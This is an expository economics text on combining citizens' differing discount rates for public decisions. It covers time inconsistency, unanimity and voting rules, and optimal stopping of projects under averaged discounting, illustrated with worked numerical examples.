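Evidence from real households depends on the same distinction between the three properties. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) studied the spending of 2,083 married couples in Spain over four consecutive quarters. They checked whether any set of stable preferences could explain each couple's purchases, given the prices, but didn't estimate how impatient the couples were.

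Only 14% of couples passed a test that required them to behave like one person with a single constant discount rate. This is no better than chance, since about 15% of randomly generated spending patterns passed too. When the test allowed husband and wife to have different constant rates, with a fixed balance of power over the whole year, 97% of couples passed. This second test is easier, but only about 41% of random patterns passed it. Single people fitted the model with one constant rate better than couples did, which suggests that combining two people's preferences is part of the reason couples fitted it poorly.

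Adams and colleagues conclude that differences in patience between spouses make households time inconsistent. Millner and Heal interpret the same result differently, arguing that a couple will keep to its plan if it fixes the balance of power at the start and then plans the whole year with two different discount rates. The weight the couple gives each spouse changes over time, following Millner and Heal's formula. On their interpretation, most couples' spending in the study is compatible with time consistency but not with time invariance.

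Millner and Heal's reading follows from the definitions, and it fits their view that a stable group of people will take account of the past. But a year is a short time to observe a couple abandoning a plan, and Adams and colleagues observed what the couples bought but not what they had intended to buy. Adams and colleagues' model also assumes that couples foresee future prices and can borrow and save freely.

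### Pairs who change their minds about work

Two experiments in Pakistan recorded both the plan and the later decision. Chaudhry and Hussain (2024), in *Fickle groups*, asked 425 female community health workers to divide household visits between two days, a week apart. The workers decided a week before the first day and again on the day itself, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. The researchers picked one of these decisions at random and had the workers carry it out, which gave them a reason to answer seriously.

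When the first day arrived, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to it than they had a week earlier, and pairs about 13% fewer. Chaudhry (2023), in *The Citizen and the State*, found reductions of about 12% for individuals and 21% for pairs in a similar experiment, in which 244 university students had to photograph the pages of a book. The dates of the work stayed fixed while the date of the decision changed, so these are real reversals.

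The pairs' bias towards the present mainly followed that of the more biased member, but it was also larger when the two members' discount rates differed more. The theory of averaging predicts this second pattern. In the student experiment, pairs in which one member had much more influence were less biased. This also fits the theory, because such a pair behaves more like a single person.

But the individuals reversed their plans too, so much of the effect must come from something other than combining different constant rates. Ordinary differences in discount rates are far too small to cause reversals within a week. If citizens discount at 1% and 7% a year, moving a decision one week closer raises the average yearly rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Reversals like the one in the land sale take decades to develop, and none of these experiments lasted longer than eight weeks.

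## Can rates be combined so that plans hold?

Jackson and Yariv proved that a government that keeps to its plans and ranks projects the same way every year must either adopt one citizen's rate or sometimes overrule a preference that all its citizens share. Economists have tried to avoid this choice by requiring later generations to agree as well, by respecting unanimity in fewer cases, by voting instead of averaging, and by making agreed plans hard to change. Each proposal helps in some way, but each also has drawbacks.

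### Asking later generations too

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, change whose agreement counts, so that their planner has to follow a wish only if every citizen of every present and future generation shares it. In the model each generation lives for one period, cares about what its descendants will consume, and ignores the past.

Both of today's citizens want the earlier three-payment project, which pays £5 million now, costs £100 million in fifty years and pays £200 million in a hundred, but a government using a 4% rate rejects it. Next year's impatient citizen will be too late for the £5 million and will count only the later payments, which together are worth minus £3 million at 7%. The generations therefore disagree about the project, so the government can reject it without overruling everyone.

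A constant rate is now possible. Feng and Ke also require every citizen of every generation to have some influence, and show that the rate must then stay below a limit.

| Citizens' tastes | Horizon | Limit | With our two citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Finite | Highest citizen's rate | 7% |
| Different | Finite | Lowest citizen's rate | 1% |
| The same or different | Infinite | Lowest citizen's rate | 1% |

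"Different" means that no citizen's utility function is a weighted combination of the others'. Strictly speaking, the limits apply only to pure time preference, but they also hold for our citizens' full discount rates because these citizens agree about growth and the elasticity.

To see where the limits come from, let βᵢ be citizen i's yearly discount factor and β the planner's. Let wᵢ be the weights of today's citizens, which add up to one, and vᵢ the weights of next year's. Today's citizens discount next year's consumption, while next year's citizens count it in full. If everyone has the same tastes, the planner's discount factor is therefore

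β = Σwᵢβᵢ + Σvᵢ.

Since every vᵢ is positive, β must be higher than an average of the citizens' discount factors, and so higher than the lowest of them. If tastes differ, the equation has to hold for each citizen separately:

βwᵢ = βᵢwᵢ + vᵢ.

This requires β to be higher than every βᵢ, which makes the planner more patient than anyone in the town.

Suppose the patient citizen cares only about parks and the impatient one only about roads. Postponing some park spending at a return of 2% a year suits the patient citizens of both years and makes no difference to the impatient ones. A government that discounts at 4% would still refuse to postpone it. To avoid such refusals, the government has to discount parks at less than 1%, and because it uses one rate for everything, it has to do the same for roads.

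If some people share tastes, the limit lies in between. It is the lowest of the groups' highest rates, where each group is made up of people with the same tastes. If park lovers have rates of 1% and 5% and road lovers have rates of 3% and 7%, the groups' highest rates are 5% and 7%, so the limit is 5%.

A planner's rate well above 1% leaves today's patient citizen with very little influence, even though the limit for citizens with the same tastes is 7%. That citizen contributes wᵢe^(-0.01t) to the planner's weight on year t. If the planner discounts at 4%, the total weight is e^(-0.04t), so wᵢ can't exceed e^(-0.03t). This allows the patient citizen at most 5% of the present generation's weight over a century, and at most 0.25% over two centuries. Over an infinite horizon the maximum falls to zero, which is why the limit on the planner's rate drops to 1%.

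Feng and Ke conclude that a near-zero pure time preference, like Stern's, is justifiable. Their result only rules out rates above the limit, so it doesn't single out one rate below it. Even a tiny difference in citizens' tastes moves the limit from the highest citizen's rate to the lowest. Our patient citizen has a pure time preference of zero, so if tastes differ, the planner's would have to be negative. A single very patient citizen could therefore force the whole government to be this patient.

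The approach also assumes that a government should count the preferences of people who don't yet exist. Stephen Marglin and others argued in the 1960s that a government should reflect only the preferences of the living, who would have reason to complain about a planner more patient than any of them.

Guillermo Calvo and Maurice Obstfeld gave later generations a say in another way in 1988. Their planner adds up everyone's lifetime wellbeing, but measures each lifetime from the person's birth instead of from the date of the decision. Suppose the planner gives someone born in year s a weight of e^(-ρs), and that person's own pure time preference is δᵢ. Their wellbeing in year t then has the weight

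e^(-ρs) × e^(-δᵢ(t-s)).

The date of the decision doesn't appear in this formula, so the weights never change and the plan holds. If the population has the same mix of ages and rates every year, the total weight on a shared good such as the flood barrier falls at exactly ρ a year, whatever the citizens' own rates are. Those rates affect only how the planner divides private consumption between people of different ages.

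This avoids the steady drift towards the most patient citizen that occurs when a planner keeps updating the weights of one fixed group, because new people keep arriving with fresh weights. But an impatient person's weight still falls with age. If ρ is 2%, a 50-year-old with a pure time preference of 6% counts for only 14% as much as a newborn. The planner also has to choose ρ, which determines how much later generations count, and citizens already disagree about that.

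### Weaker forms of unanimity

Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, consider only the people in the group but set a stricter test for unanimity. Under this test, which they call consensus Pareto, the planner must follow a shared preference only if each citizen would still gain at every other citizen's discount rate as well as their own. They argue that patience depends partly on upbringing, education and income, not just taste, so a society shouldn't have to endorse a trade that looks good only because some of its members grew up poor.

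If citizens' tastes differ, a planner with a constant rate can average their utility functions but not their rates. A planner who mixed several rates would value a benefit next year at the average of the discount factors βⱼ, and one in two years at the average of βⱼ². For the planner's rate to be constant, the second average must be the square of the first, which happens only if the βⱼ have no variance. All the weight must therefore go to one citizen's rate.

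Hayashi and Lombardi also require that the planner treat citizens alike and that a small change in one citizen's rate not make the social rate jump. The planner must then always use the rate at a fixed place in the ranking, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. With two citizens, it must always use the lower rate or always use the higher one.

The weaker condition doesn't help much in our town. The two citizens have the same tastes, so checking each one's gain at the other's rate adds nothing, and a rate of 4% remains impossible. The condition does help when tastes differ, but then the planner can block trades that everyone wants. Suppose the town could postpone £100 million of parks for ten years and get £135 million, and bring forward £100 million of roads by ten years and get £74 million. The patient park lover would gain £22 million and the impatient road lover £24 million. A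 planner that discounts at 7% and weights them equally would refuse, because at that rate the £33 million loss on the parks exceeds the £24 million gain on the roads.

A true compromise rate becomes possible if unanimity has to hold only for choices between single payments. Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021), in *Decreasing Impatience*, show that the planner should then use a geometric mean of citizens' discount factors. This is the only method that respects unanimity about single payments, compares two dates using only citizens' discount factors for those dates, and is time consistent. With equal weights, our citizens' discount factors combine into

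√(e^(-0.01t) × e^(-0.07t)) = e^(-0.04t),

which is a constant rate of 4%. The method works because discount factors for successive periods multiply, and a geometric mean preserves products. In the land sale, the government would choose £100 million in year 30 over £130 million in year 40 today, and would make the same choice when year 30 arrived.

The three-payment project shows the drawback, since the government rejects it against everyone's wishes. The government can also accept a project that nobody wants. Suppose a power station costs £5 million now, brings in £100 million in fifty years and needs a £200 million clean-up in a hundred. The patient citizen opposes it because of the clean-up and the impatient one because of the initial cost, but at 4% the project is worth £4.9 million, so the government would build it. This is a serious weakness because projects with late clean-up costs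 are among those for which the discount rate matters most.

### Judging a project at several rates

A government could also keep the whole set of rates instead of reducing it to one number. An early draft of Chambers and Echenique's *On Multiple Discount Rates* compares three ways of doing this. It notes that official American guidance gave a range of 1% to 7% for projects spanning generations.

Under the most cautious rule, the government prefers one option to another only if it has the higher present value at every citizen's rate. These rankings never reverse, because a citizen with a constant rate never switches preference between the two options as time passes. But the rule leaves many pairs of options unranked. The patient citizen wants the flood barrier and the impatient one doesn't, so the rule can't rank building it against doing nothing, which in practice favours whatever the town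 is already doing.

The result also depends on which rates are in the set. The three-payment project passes if the set contains only 1% and 7%, but it fails if the set also includes every rate in between, because the project's value is negative at many of them. Chambers and Echenique (2020), in *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters*, work out which comparisons hold at every rate in such an interval.

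Averaging the discount factors is another of the three rules. It ranks everything but produces the reversals that started the problem.

Under the remaining rule, maxmin, the government judges each option by the citizen who values it least. Present values at different rates aren't directly comparable, so the government first converts each one into a constant yearly income, starting at once and lasting forever, that the citizen would consider equally good. If β is the citizen's yearly discount factor, this income is (1 - β) times the present value. The flood barrier is worth £2.7 million a year to the patient citizen and minus £6.7 million a year to the impatient one, so the town doesn't build it.

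Maxmin doesn't make plans hold either. In the land sale, it reverses the government's choice in the opposite direction from averaging.

| Date of decision | Option | Patient citizen | Impatient citizen | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Sell in year 30 | £737,000 a year | £828,000 a year | £737,000 |
| Today | Sell in year 40 | £867,000 a year | £534,000 a year | £534,000 |
| Year 30 | Sell in year 30 | £995,000 a year | £6,761,000 a year | £995,000 |
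| Year 30 | Sell in year 40 | £1,170,000 a year | £4,364,000 a year | £1,170,000 |

Today the government plans to sell in year 30, because the impatient citizen places little value on the later sale. When year 30 arrives, the patient citizen values both options less than the impatient citizen does, because a lump sum yields only a small permanent income at 1%. The government therefore waits instead of selling.

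Under maxmin, the choice between two projects can also depend on payments that are the same in both. Chambers and Echenique give an example with yearly discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8. A payment of 1 next year ranks above a payment of 2 the year after, but the ranking reverses if both options also include a payment of 5 now.

The published version of *On Multiple Discount Rates* (2018) adds a rule that mixes averaging and maxmin. Under this rule, a government that is sure only that the patient citizen deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight would average using whichever weight in that range makes the project look worst. Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* treats the choice between averaging and maxmin as a question of fairness. Averaging follows if the planner ignores how well off each generation already is, while maxmin lets the planner prefer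 a more even spread of wellbeing over time.

Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, soften maxmin by adding a penalty to the value calculated at each less credible rate, which makes that value less likely to be the lowest. With a penalty of £10 million a year on the 7% rate, the flood barrier would pass. They acknowledge that a planner using their rule is still time inconsistent.

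### Voting on the rate

A vote between spending plans can produce a constant rate without averaging. In *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, Millner and Heal imagine a group that owns an asset in common, such as a fishery or a sovereign wealth fund. Its members differ only in pure time preference. Each receives a fixed share of what the group consumes and proposes the spending plan they prefer. The plan of the member with the median rate beats every other proposal.

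The median member's plan wins the vote because the proposals can be ordered by patience. A more patient member's plan starts with lower consumption and ends with higher consumption, and any two plans cross only once. Each voter therefore likes a plan less the further it is from their own in either direction. The median member's rate is constant, so the group has no reason to abandon the plan later if its membership stays the same.

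Votes on arbitrary projects can cycle, so that every option loses to another, as Millner and Heal note, citing Jackson and Yariv. Suppose a third citizen, who discounts at 4%, joins the first two. The town can accept the three-payment project, invest £6 million now to receive £42 million in fifty years, or do nothing. The present values, in millions of pounds, are as follows.

| Option | Citizen at 1% | Citizen at 4% | Citizen at 7% |
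|---|---|---|---|
| Three-payment project | 17.9 | -4.9 | 2.2 |
| £6 million investment | 19.5 | -0.3 | -4.7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three-payment project beats doing nothing by two votes to one, doing nothing beats the investment, and the investment beats the three-payment project, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the citizens vote on the rate instead, they choose 4%, which leads them to do nothing even though a majority prefers the three-payment project to doing nothing.

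Millner and Heal compare voting with a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing. If the group can bind itself forever, every member prefers the planner's efficient division of consumption to voting, even with the best possible fixed shares.

A planner who cannot bind later planners has to choose the best action today, knowing that they will depart from the plan. The group then saves as if its pure time preference were the mean of its members' rates, provided that the elasticity is 1 and the weights make each member's wellbeing count equally when consumption is constant. If members vote instead, the group uses the median rate. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the median was less than half the mean because a few respondents gave very high figures. Applying the model to those answers, Millner and Heal find that most members prefer voting, and that it gives the group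 higher total wellbeing under a wide range of assumptions. They suggest a pure time preference of about 0.5%.

The comparison is closer when nobody can check members' true rates. But voting then has another advantage, because with equal shares no one gains by lying about their rate. Averaging gives members a reason to exaggerate. If our patient citizen claimed a rate of zero, the average value of the flood barrier's benefit would rise from £184 million to £500 million.

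The median works less well in a divided town. If 51 people out of 100 discount at 1% and the rest at 7%, the median is 1%. If two of the patient people move away and two impatient ones replace them, the median becomes 7%, and the barrier's benefit drops from £368 million to £0.9 million. Voting also doesn't account for how much each side stands to lose, and new voters can still overturn the plan if they change the median.

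### Doubting one's own rate

People might disagree less about discount rates if they were less certain of their own views. In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), Antony Millner considers people who hold a definite view but accept that they may later change their minds. As Chambers and colleagues summarise the result, such people come to agree about the discount rate for the distant future. If each thinks a change of mind is unlikely, that rate is close to the lowest that any of them would have chosen if they had no doubts.

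Our two citizens can illustrate this. Suppose each sees a 1% chance per year of adopting the other's view, and trusts the judgement of their future self. If A(t) and B(t) are the discount factors of the patient and the impatient citizen, then

A′ = -0.01A + 0.01(B - A)

B′ = -0.07B + 0.01(A - B).

The first term in each line is the citizen's own discounting, and the second allows for a change of mind. Solving the two equations gives the following forward rates and present values of a £1 billion benefit.

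| Years | Patient forward rate | Impatient forward rate | Patient value | Impatient value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 7.0% | £1,000m | £1,000m |
| 30 | 1.7% | 4.4% | £641m | £176m |
| 50 | 1.8% | 2.8% | £450m | £87m |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.9% | £180m | £29m |

Both forward rates approach 1.84%. If the chance of changing one's mind were only 0.1% a year, they would approach 1.1%, though the impatient citizen's rate would take longer to get there.

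Doubt greatly narrows the gap between the two citizens' valuations of the flood barrier. The patient citizen values its benefit at about six times as much as the impatient one does, compared with about 400 times when neither has doubts. The remaining gap never closes, because it comes from the early decades, when the two still discount at different rates. The barrier's £100 million cost lies between their valuations, so they still disagree about building it. A government that averages their valuations would also still face a falling rate and could reverse its plans, though the two citizens would disagree less over long horizons.

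The argument depends on why people expect to change their minds. Someone who might be persuaded by a better argument has a reason to defer to their later view. Someone who expects illness or hardship to make them more impatient may not want their later view to count at all. The model also relies on people having some doubt about their current view, so it doesn't apply to someone who is certain that pure time preference should be zero.

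### Making a plan hard to change

The government's plans may survive even when its ranking changes over time, provided that changing them requires everyone's consent. In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner show that an efficient plan is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the group can't later find another plan that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If the group could find one at some later date, it could have planned from the start to keep consumption the same until that date and then switch, so the original plan would not have been efficient.

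In the land sale, the patient citizen would lose £17.6 million if the town sold in year 30 instead of waiting. The plan holds because that citizen can veto the change.

The veto works here because both citizens share whatever the money buys. Suppose instead that each receives half the proceeds in cash. Selling in year 30 then costs the patient citizen £8.8 million and gains the impatient one £17.7 million. If the impatient citizen pays the patient one £10 million, both are better off selling, so they abandon the plan to wait. Both would have preferred that deal from the start, so the plan to wait and split the proceeds equally was never efficient. A renegotiation-proof plan has to include all such side payments in advance.

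Heal and Millner think this gives a good reason to stick to the first plan because, as with the twins, revising it would penalise patience. But they also admit that it is difficult to explain why the preferences of the people who happened to make the first plan should govern everyone afterwards.

Requiring unanimous consent protects bad compromises as well as good ones. If the town had promised in year 0 to sell in year 30, the impatient citizen could likewise hold it to that promise. The rule therefore doesn't help anyone choose the first plan, and it gives great power to whoever chooses it.

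It also depends on someone always being left to object. Heal and Millner's proof applies to a group whose members and preferences stay the same. Waiting ten years for the higher land price earns 2.6% a year, so if everyone alive in year 30 has a discount rate above that, they will all vote to sell.

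## What happens to a decision about when to end a project?

In the land sale, the town knew both dates and both prices from the start. A government running a research programme can't fix the best closing date in advance, because that depends on how the research goes. It can plan to close the programme if its value falls to a certain threshold, but our two citizens disagree about what the threshold should be. A government that averages their valuations will also keep revising its plan, raising the threshold as the programme's value falls.

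### A programme that the government can end only once

Mathematicians call choosing the best moment for a one-off action an optimal stopping problem. In *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023) study a government that has to decide when to end a research and development project on behalf of citizens with different discount rates. Suppose the project is worth X if it continues, and ending it would free staff, buildings and equipment worth a fixed sum K. The payoff from ending it is then K − X. The government can't restart the project, but it never has to end it at a loss. In the example, K is £100 million, and X is also in millions of pounds.

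The value X follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that its percentage changes are random and that past changes don't help anyone predict later ones. In symbols,

dX = μX dt + σX dW.

Here dX is the change in X over a very short time dt, and dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. The drift μ is the average growth rate, and the volatility σ determines the size of the random fluctuations. With a drift of 2% and a volatility of 20%, a programme worth 100 today has about a two-in-three chance of being worth between 82 and 122 in a year.

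In this model, the citizens agree about X and differ only in their discount rates, which is a considerable simplification. Officials would have to discount a research programme's future results to work out what it is worth, so in practice the citizens would probably disagree about X as well.

### The best threshold at a single rate

The government can gain by waiting after X drops below 100. If X falls further, it can still end the programme and collect a larger payoff, and if X recovers, it will have avoided closing a good programme. But waiting also delays the payoff, which the decision maker discounts. The best rule is to wait until X falls to some stopping threshold, a, below 100.

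If X now equals x, the time it will take to fall to a is random. The expected discount factor over that wait is (a/x)^f(r), where

f(r) = √((μ/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²) + μ/σ² − ½.

The number f(r) rises with the discount rate, so distant thresholds are worth less to impatient people. The plan to stop at a is worth

(K − a) × (a/x)^f(r).

A lower threshold increases the payoff, K − a, but also lengthens the wait. At the best threshold these two effects balance, so 1/(K − a) = f(r)/a, which gives

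a = K × f(r) / (1 + f(r)).

The formula no longer contains the current value x, so someone with one constant discount rate chooses the same threshold whether the programme is now worth 200 or 60, and has no reason to change it later.

With a drift of 2% and a volatility of 20%, μ/σ² is one half, and f(r) simplifies to √(50r). This makes f 0.707 for the patient citizen and 1.871 for the impatient one, with thresholds of 41.4 and 65.2 respectively. When X is 60, ending the programme pays £40 million immediately, but the patient citizen values waiting at £45.1 million. The impatient citizen would already have ended the programme, because X is below 65.2.

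Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable because the government can benefit from a large fall in X by ending the programme, while a large rise does not force it to end the programme at a loss. If volatility were 30%, the thresholds would be 21.2 and 50.0.

### Why the government's threshold moves

Under linear aggregation, the government values a plan to stop at a by averaging the two citizens' valuations:

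(K − a) × ½[(a/x)^0.707 + (a/x)^1.871].

This time x doesn't drop out. The best threshold still has the form K × F/(1 + F), but F is now a weighted average of 0.707 and 1.871. Each citizen's weight is their share of the total in the square brackets, and that share depends on how far X still has to fall.

| Value of the programme now | Patient citizen's weight | Planned stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|
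| 200 | 84% | 47.1 |
| 100 | 68% | 51.8 |
| 80 | 61% | 53.6 |
| 60 | 52% | 55.8 |
| 56.3 | 50% | 56.3 |

When X is 100, the government plans to stop once it falls to 51.8. There is an even chance that this will take more than 24 years. The impatient citizen discounts the payoff heavily over that long, so the patient citizen's valuation makes up most of the average. When X is 60, the planned threshold is 55.8, and there is an even chance of reaching it within about three and a half months, so the two citizens' valuations count almost equally in the average. The government actually stops at 56.3, where its planned threshold equals the programme's current value.

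The land sale plan reversed for the same reason, but there time alone brought the decision closer. Here the government changes its plan only when X changes. If X recovers from 60 to 100, the government again plans to stop at 51.8.

### Strotz's three responses

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz described three ways people may respond when they will later want to change their plans. If they foresee the change, they can bind themselves to the original plan or choose a plan they will be willing to keep. If they don't foresee it, they keep replanning, each time expecting to stick to the new plan. The following table shows the value of different thresholds, in millions of pounds, when X is 100.

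| Threshold | Patient citizen | Impatient citizen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.4 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| 51.8 | 30.3 | 14.1 | 22.2 |
| 56.3 | 29.1 | 14.9 | 22.0 |
| 65.2 | 25.7 | 15.6 | 20.7 |

A government that can bind its successors would choose to end the programme when its value falls to 51.8. It might bind them by passing a law that guarantees funding until then. The law would have to be hard to repeal, because at a value of 55, ending the programme would be worth £45 million to the government of the day, while waiting for 51.8 would be worth only £44.7 million.

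By binding itself, the government raises the average value by only about £0.16 million, or less than 1%, compared with stopping at 56.3. The effects on individual citizens are larger. The patient citizen gains £1.2 million, while the impatient one loses £0.8 million and would have good reason to oppose the law. The government could do slightly better still by committing to a threshold that falls over the years, because the patient citizen's weight in the original plan grows.

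A naive government plans to end the programme when X falls to 51.8 and believes that it will. As X falls, it revises this threshold upwards, and if it considers only fixed thresholds, it ends the programme at 56.3. If it also considers thresholds that fall over time, waiting looks more attractive and it stops at a somewhat lower value. It therefore expects the programme to last longer than it will, and might, for example, sign a longer lease on a laboratory than it would have if it had foreseen its own decision.

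Strotz called the remaining response consistent planning. The government accepts that it can't control later decisions, predicts what later governments will do, and chooses the best action given that prediction. In our example, it therefore plans from the start to stop at 56.3.

### A threshold that later governments will keep

An equilibrium threshold is one from which no later decision maker wants to depart, given that all the others follow it. Deng and colleagues show that the lowest such threshold under linear aggregation is

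a* = K × f̄ / (1 + f̄),

where f̄ is the plain average of the citizens' values of f(r). The citizens get equal weight because no waiting time remains once X reaches the threshold, so neither citizen discounts the payoff at all. In the example f̄ is 1.289 and a* is 56.3.

The plan to stop at 51.8 fails this test because a government that finds X at 55 would rather stop immediately. With a threshold of 56.3, waiting is worth more than stopping at every higher value of X, so no government wants to stop early.

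Deng and colleagues prove that every threshold from a* up to K is an equilibrium in their sense. Suppose everyone expects all later governments to end the programme whenever it is worth 80 or less. A government that finds X at 79 gains nothing by keeping the programme open, since its successor would close it a moment later. The expectation therefore sustains itself, even though both citizens would be better off with a threshold of 56.3. If X starts at 100, the average value of the plan is £15.1 million with a threshold of 80, compared with £22.0 million with 56.3. Deng and colleagues show that the lowest equilibrium gives the highest average value wherever X starts, and they treat it as the one to choose.

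That choice requires some coordination between governments, which the theorem doesn't provide. A stricter definition removes the problem in this example by also requiring that a government at the threshold can't gain by keeping the programme open for a short time before the usual rule resumes. A threshold of 80 fails this requirement. If X fell by £1 during the wait, the government would gain £1 from the larger payoff, but if X rose by £1, it would lose only about 32p, because it could still stop later. Since rises and falls are about equally likely over a short time, the government would gain on average by waiting.

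Only 56.3 passes the stricter test. At that threshold, the value of waiting and the payoff from stopping change at the same rate as X changes. Economists call this condition smooth pasting and normally use it to find stopping thresholds. It holds for the government's average but for neither citizen separately. Just above 56.3, a £1 fall in X raises the value of the plan by 55p for the patient citizen and by £1.45 for the impatient one. The average increase is £1, which matches the change in the payoff from stopping.

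### Why disagreement delays the decision

If both citizens discounted at 4%, the mean of their rates, they would stop the programme at 58.6, but the government waits until 56.3. Disagreement therefore keeps it open longer than agreement on the mean rate would.

In *Weighted discounting*, Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020) found this effect in decisions to invest. They studied weighted discount functions, which, like the one our government uses, are weighted averages of constant-rate discount factors. This class also includes hyperbolic curves. By a theorem from 1928, a discount function belongs to the class exactly when it is continuous and decreasing and its successive derivatives alternate in sign. An average of weighted discount functions is still in the class, so the results also cover groups whose members use such functions instead of constant rates.

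In the thesis *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, Wei (2016) calls one group more diverse than another if its discount factor is at least as high as the other's at every horizon. Wei proves that this is equivalent to a condition on the spread of the groups' rates, known as infinite-order stochastic dominance. Roughly, this means that a broad class of cautious people who wanted a high number would rather draw one at random from the less diverse group's rates.

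When two groups have the same mean rate, the measure matches the ordinary meaning of diversity, at least in simple cases. Our pair counts as more diverse than two people who agree on 4%, because spreading out the rates raises the average discount factor. But the measure also depends on the level of the rates, so it might be better described as a measure of how lightly a group discounts. A group that agrees on 1% counts as more diverse than one that agrees on 7%, though neither contains any disagreement. Similarly, Wei's illustration treats a single rate of 5.25% as more diverse than a single rate of 8.25%.

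It also leaves some groups unranked. Compared with a group that agrees on 3%, our pair has a lower discount factor for the first 24 years and a higher one afterwards, so neither is more diverse.

In the investment problem, the government can pay a fixed cost I to receive a project worth X, and it can choose when to do so. The best threshold has the form

x* = I × A / (A − 1),

where A is an average, over the citizens, of a number that rises with each one's discount rate. That number rises more and more slowly as the rate increases. The average over two different rates is therefore lower than the number at their mean, and a lower A raises the threshold.

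Suppose X has no drift and a volatility of 20%. The impatient citizen would invest once the project was worth 1.70 times its cost, while the patient one would wait until it was worth 3.73 times. If both discounted at 4%, they would invest at twice the cost. Under linear aggregation, the pair would wait until the project was worth 2.11 times its cost. Ebert and colleagues describe this delay as greater risk-taking, because the group passes up a certain gain in the hope of a larger one.

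The research programme shows that a more diverse group discounts the future less heavily but also has more trouble keeping to its plans. With a starting value of 100, disagreement would lower the threshold from 58.6 to 51.8 if the government could bind its successors. Because it can't, the threshold falls only to 56.3. Wei shows that the effect of lighter discounting is always larger in the investment problem, so a more diverse group never invests earlier.

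The result applies only to groups that the measure can rank, so it doesn't mean that more disagreement always causes delay. If everyone in a group agreed on a discount rate of 1% and one member then moved to 7%, the group would invest earlier, because its mean rate would also rise.

### Projects that cost money to end

The order of costs and benefits also affects whether disagreement delays a decision. Suppose an old research reactor costs £X million a year to keep safe, and the government can end this expense by dismantling it for £100 million. Dismantling costs money upfront but saves money later, so the patient citizen wants it sooner.

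Tan, Wei and Zhou (2018), in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*, analyse a problem of this kind, in which the yearly cost follows geometric Brownian motion without drift. For each rate, let

α(r) = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Smooth pasting then gives the threshold

x* = K × average of α(r) / average of [(α(r) − 1)/r].

With a volatility of 20%, the patient citizen would dismantle the reactor once keeping it cost £3.7 million a year, and the impatient one would wait until it cost £11.9 million. If both agreed on a rate of 4%, their threshold would be £8.0 million. With their differing rates it is £6.7 million, so disagreement makes the government act earlier in this example.

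Wei and Wei (2024), in *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting*, reach a similar conclusion for a firm that can add capacity but never remove it. The firm pays a fixed cost for each extra unit and earns an uncertain income from it for ever. Its threshold for expanding depends on the same ratio of averages as the reactor's. If our two citizens owned the firm equally, they would expand at a level of demand 17% lower than would owners who agreed on a 4% rate.

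Investing means something different in this model than in that of Ebert and colleagues, and Wei and Wei use attitudes to risk to explain the apparent contradiction between the results. In the earlier model, an investor who waits remains exposed to an uncertain project value, while in the later one, an investor who expands pays a known cost for uncertain income. In both cases, a discount rate that falls as the horizon lengthens encourages the riskier choice.

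A simpler explanation is that the two models time costs and benefits differently. In the model of Ebert and colleagues, the cost and the benefit arrive together, so investing later delays both, and lighter discounting reduces the loss from waiting. In the capacity model, the firm pays the cost first and earns the income over many years. Lighter discounting of distant years makes that income worth more, which gives the firm a reason to invest sooner.

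Wei and Wei also warn that the answer depends on the benchmark. They compare groups that apply the same discount rate to the immediate future, which for our pair is 4%. Earlier research on investors who favour the present often used the lowest rate in the average instead. Our pair would expand later than owners who discounted at that rate, 1%, so the same behaviour can look hasty or slow depending on the comparison. The mean rate seems the better benchmark for judging the effect of disagreement, because the lowest rate is the patient citizen's own.

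### When no threshold holds

The government may have no stable rule for dismantling the reactor. Suppose first that the yearly cost is fixed at £3 million. If nobody ever dismantles the reactor, the total cost has a present value of £300 million for the patient citizen and £43 million for the impatient one. The average is £171 million, so the government would rather pay £100 million to dismantle the reactor.

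But if it expects next year's government to do the job, waiting a year costs £2.9 million in upkeep and reduces the present value of the dismantling bill to £96.1 million. The total is about £99.1 million, so waiting is better. Next year's government will reason the same way. Each government wants someone to dismantle the reactor but would rather leave the job to its successor, and no fixed rule based only on the yearly cost can satisfy them all.

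Random changes in the cost can remove this problem, because a government that waits also takes the risk that upkeep will become more expensive. Tan and colleagues show that the smooth-pasting threshold is an equilibrium only if

x* ≥ K × average of r.

The right-hand side is what the government saves per year by postponing the dismantling bill, which is £4 million for our pair. The condition holds at 20% volatility, where their threshold is £6.7 million, but fails at 5% volatility, where the threshold is £3.4 million.

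No other threshold works in that case either. If the threshold is above £3.4 million, a government that found the cost just below it would want to dismantle the reactor immediately. If the threshold is below £4 million, a government that found the cost at the threshold would want to wait, because postponing the bill would save more than a year's upkeep. These two ranges cover every threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that more complicated rules based on the current cost fail too.

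For our two citizens, the equilibrium disappears when volatility falls below about 8.6%. At 20% volatility, it would disappear only if their rates were much further apart, such as 1% and 20%. The threshold would then be £10.1 million, below the £10.5 million saved each year by waiting. The problem therefore seems most relevant to steady costs, which might well include the cost of guarding an old nuclear site.

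Smooth pasting still produces a number in these cases, so the failure is easy to miss. Economists can usually rely on the method when everyone discounts at the same constant rate, but with averaged rates they also have to check that later governments would stick to the answer. Wei and Wei find that the same condition can fail in their capacity model, and that failure is more likely when the discount rate falls more steeply.

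The research programme avoids this difficulty because ending it brings in money, so postponing the decision once X is below the threshold only delays the payoff. Deng and colleagues' formula gives an equilibrium for the programme however far apart the citizens' rates are.

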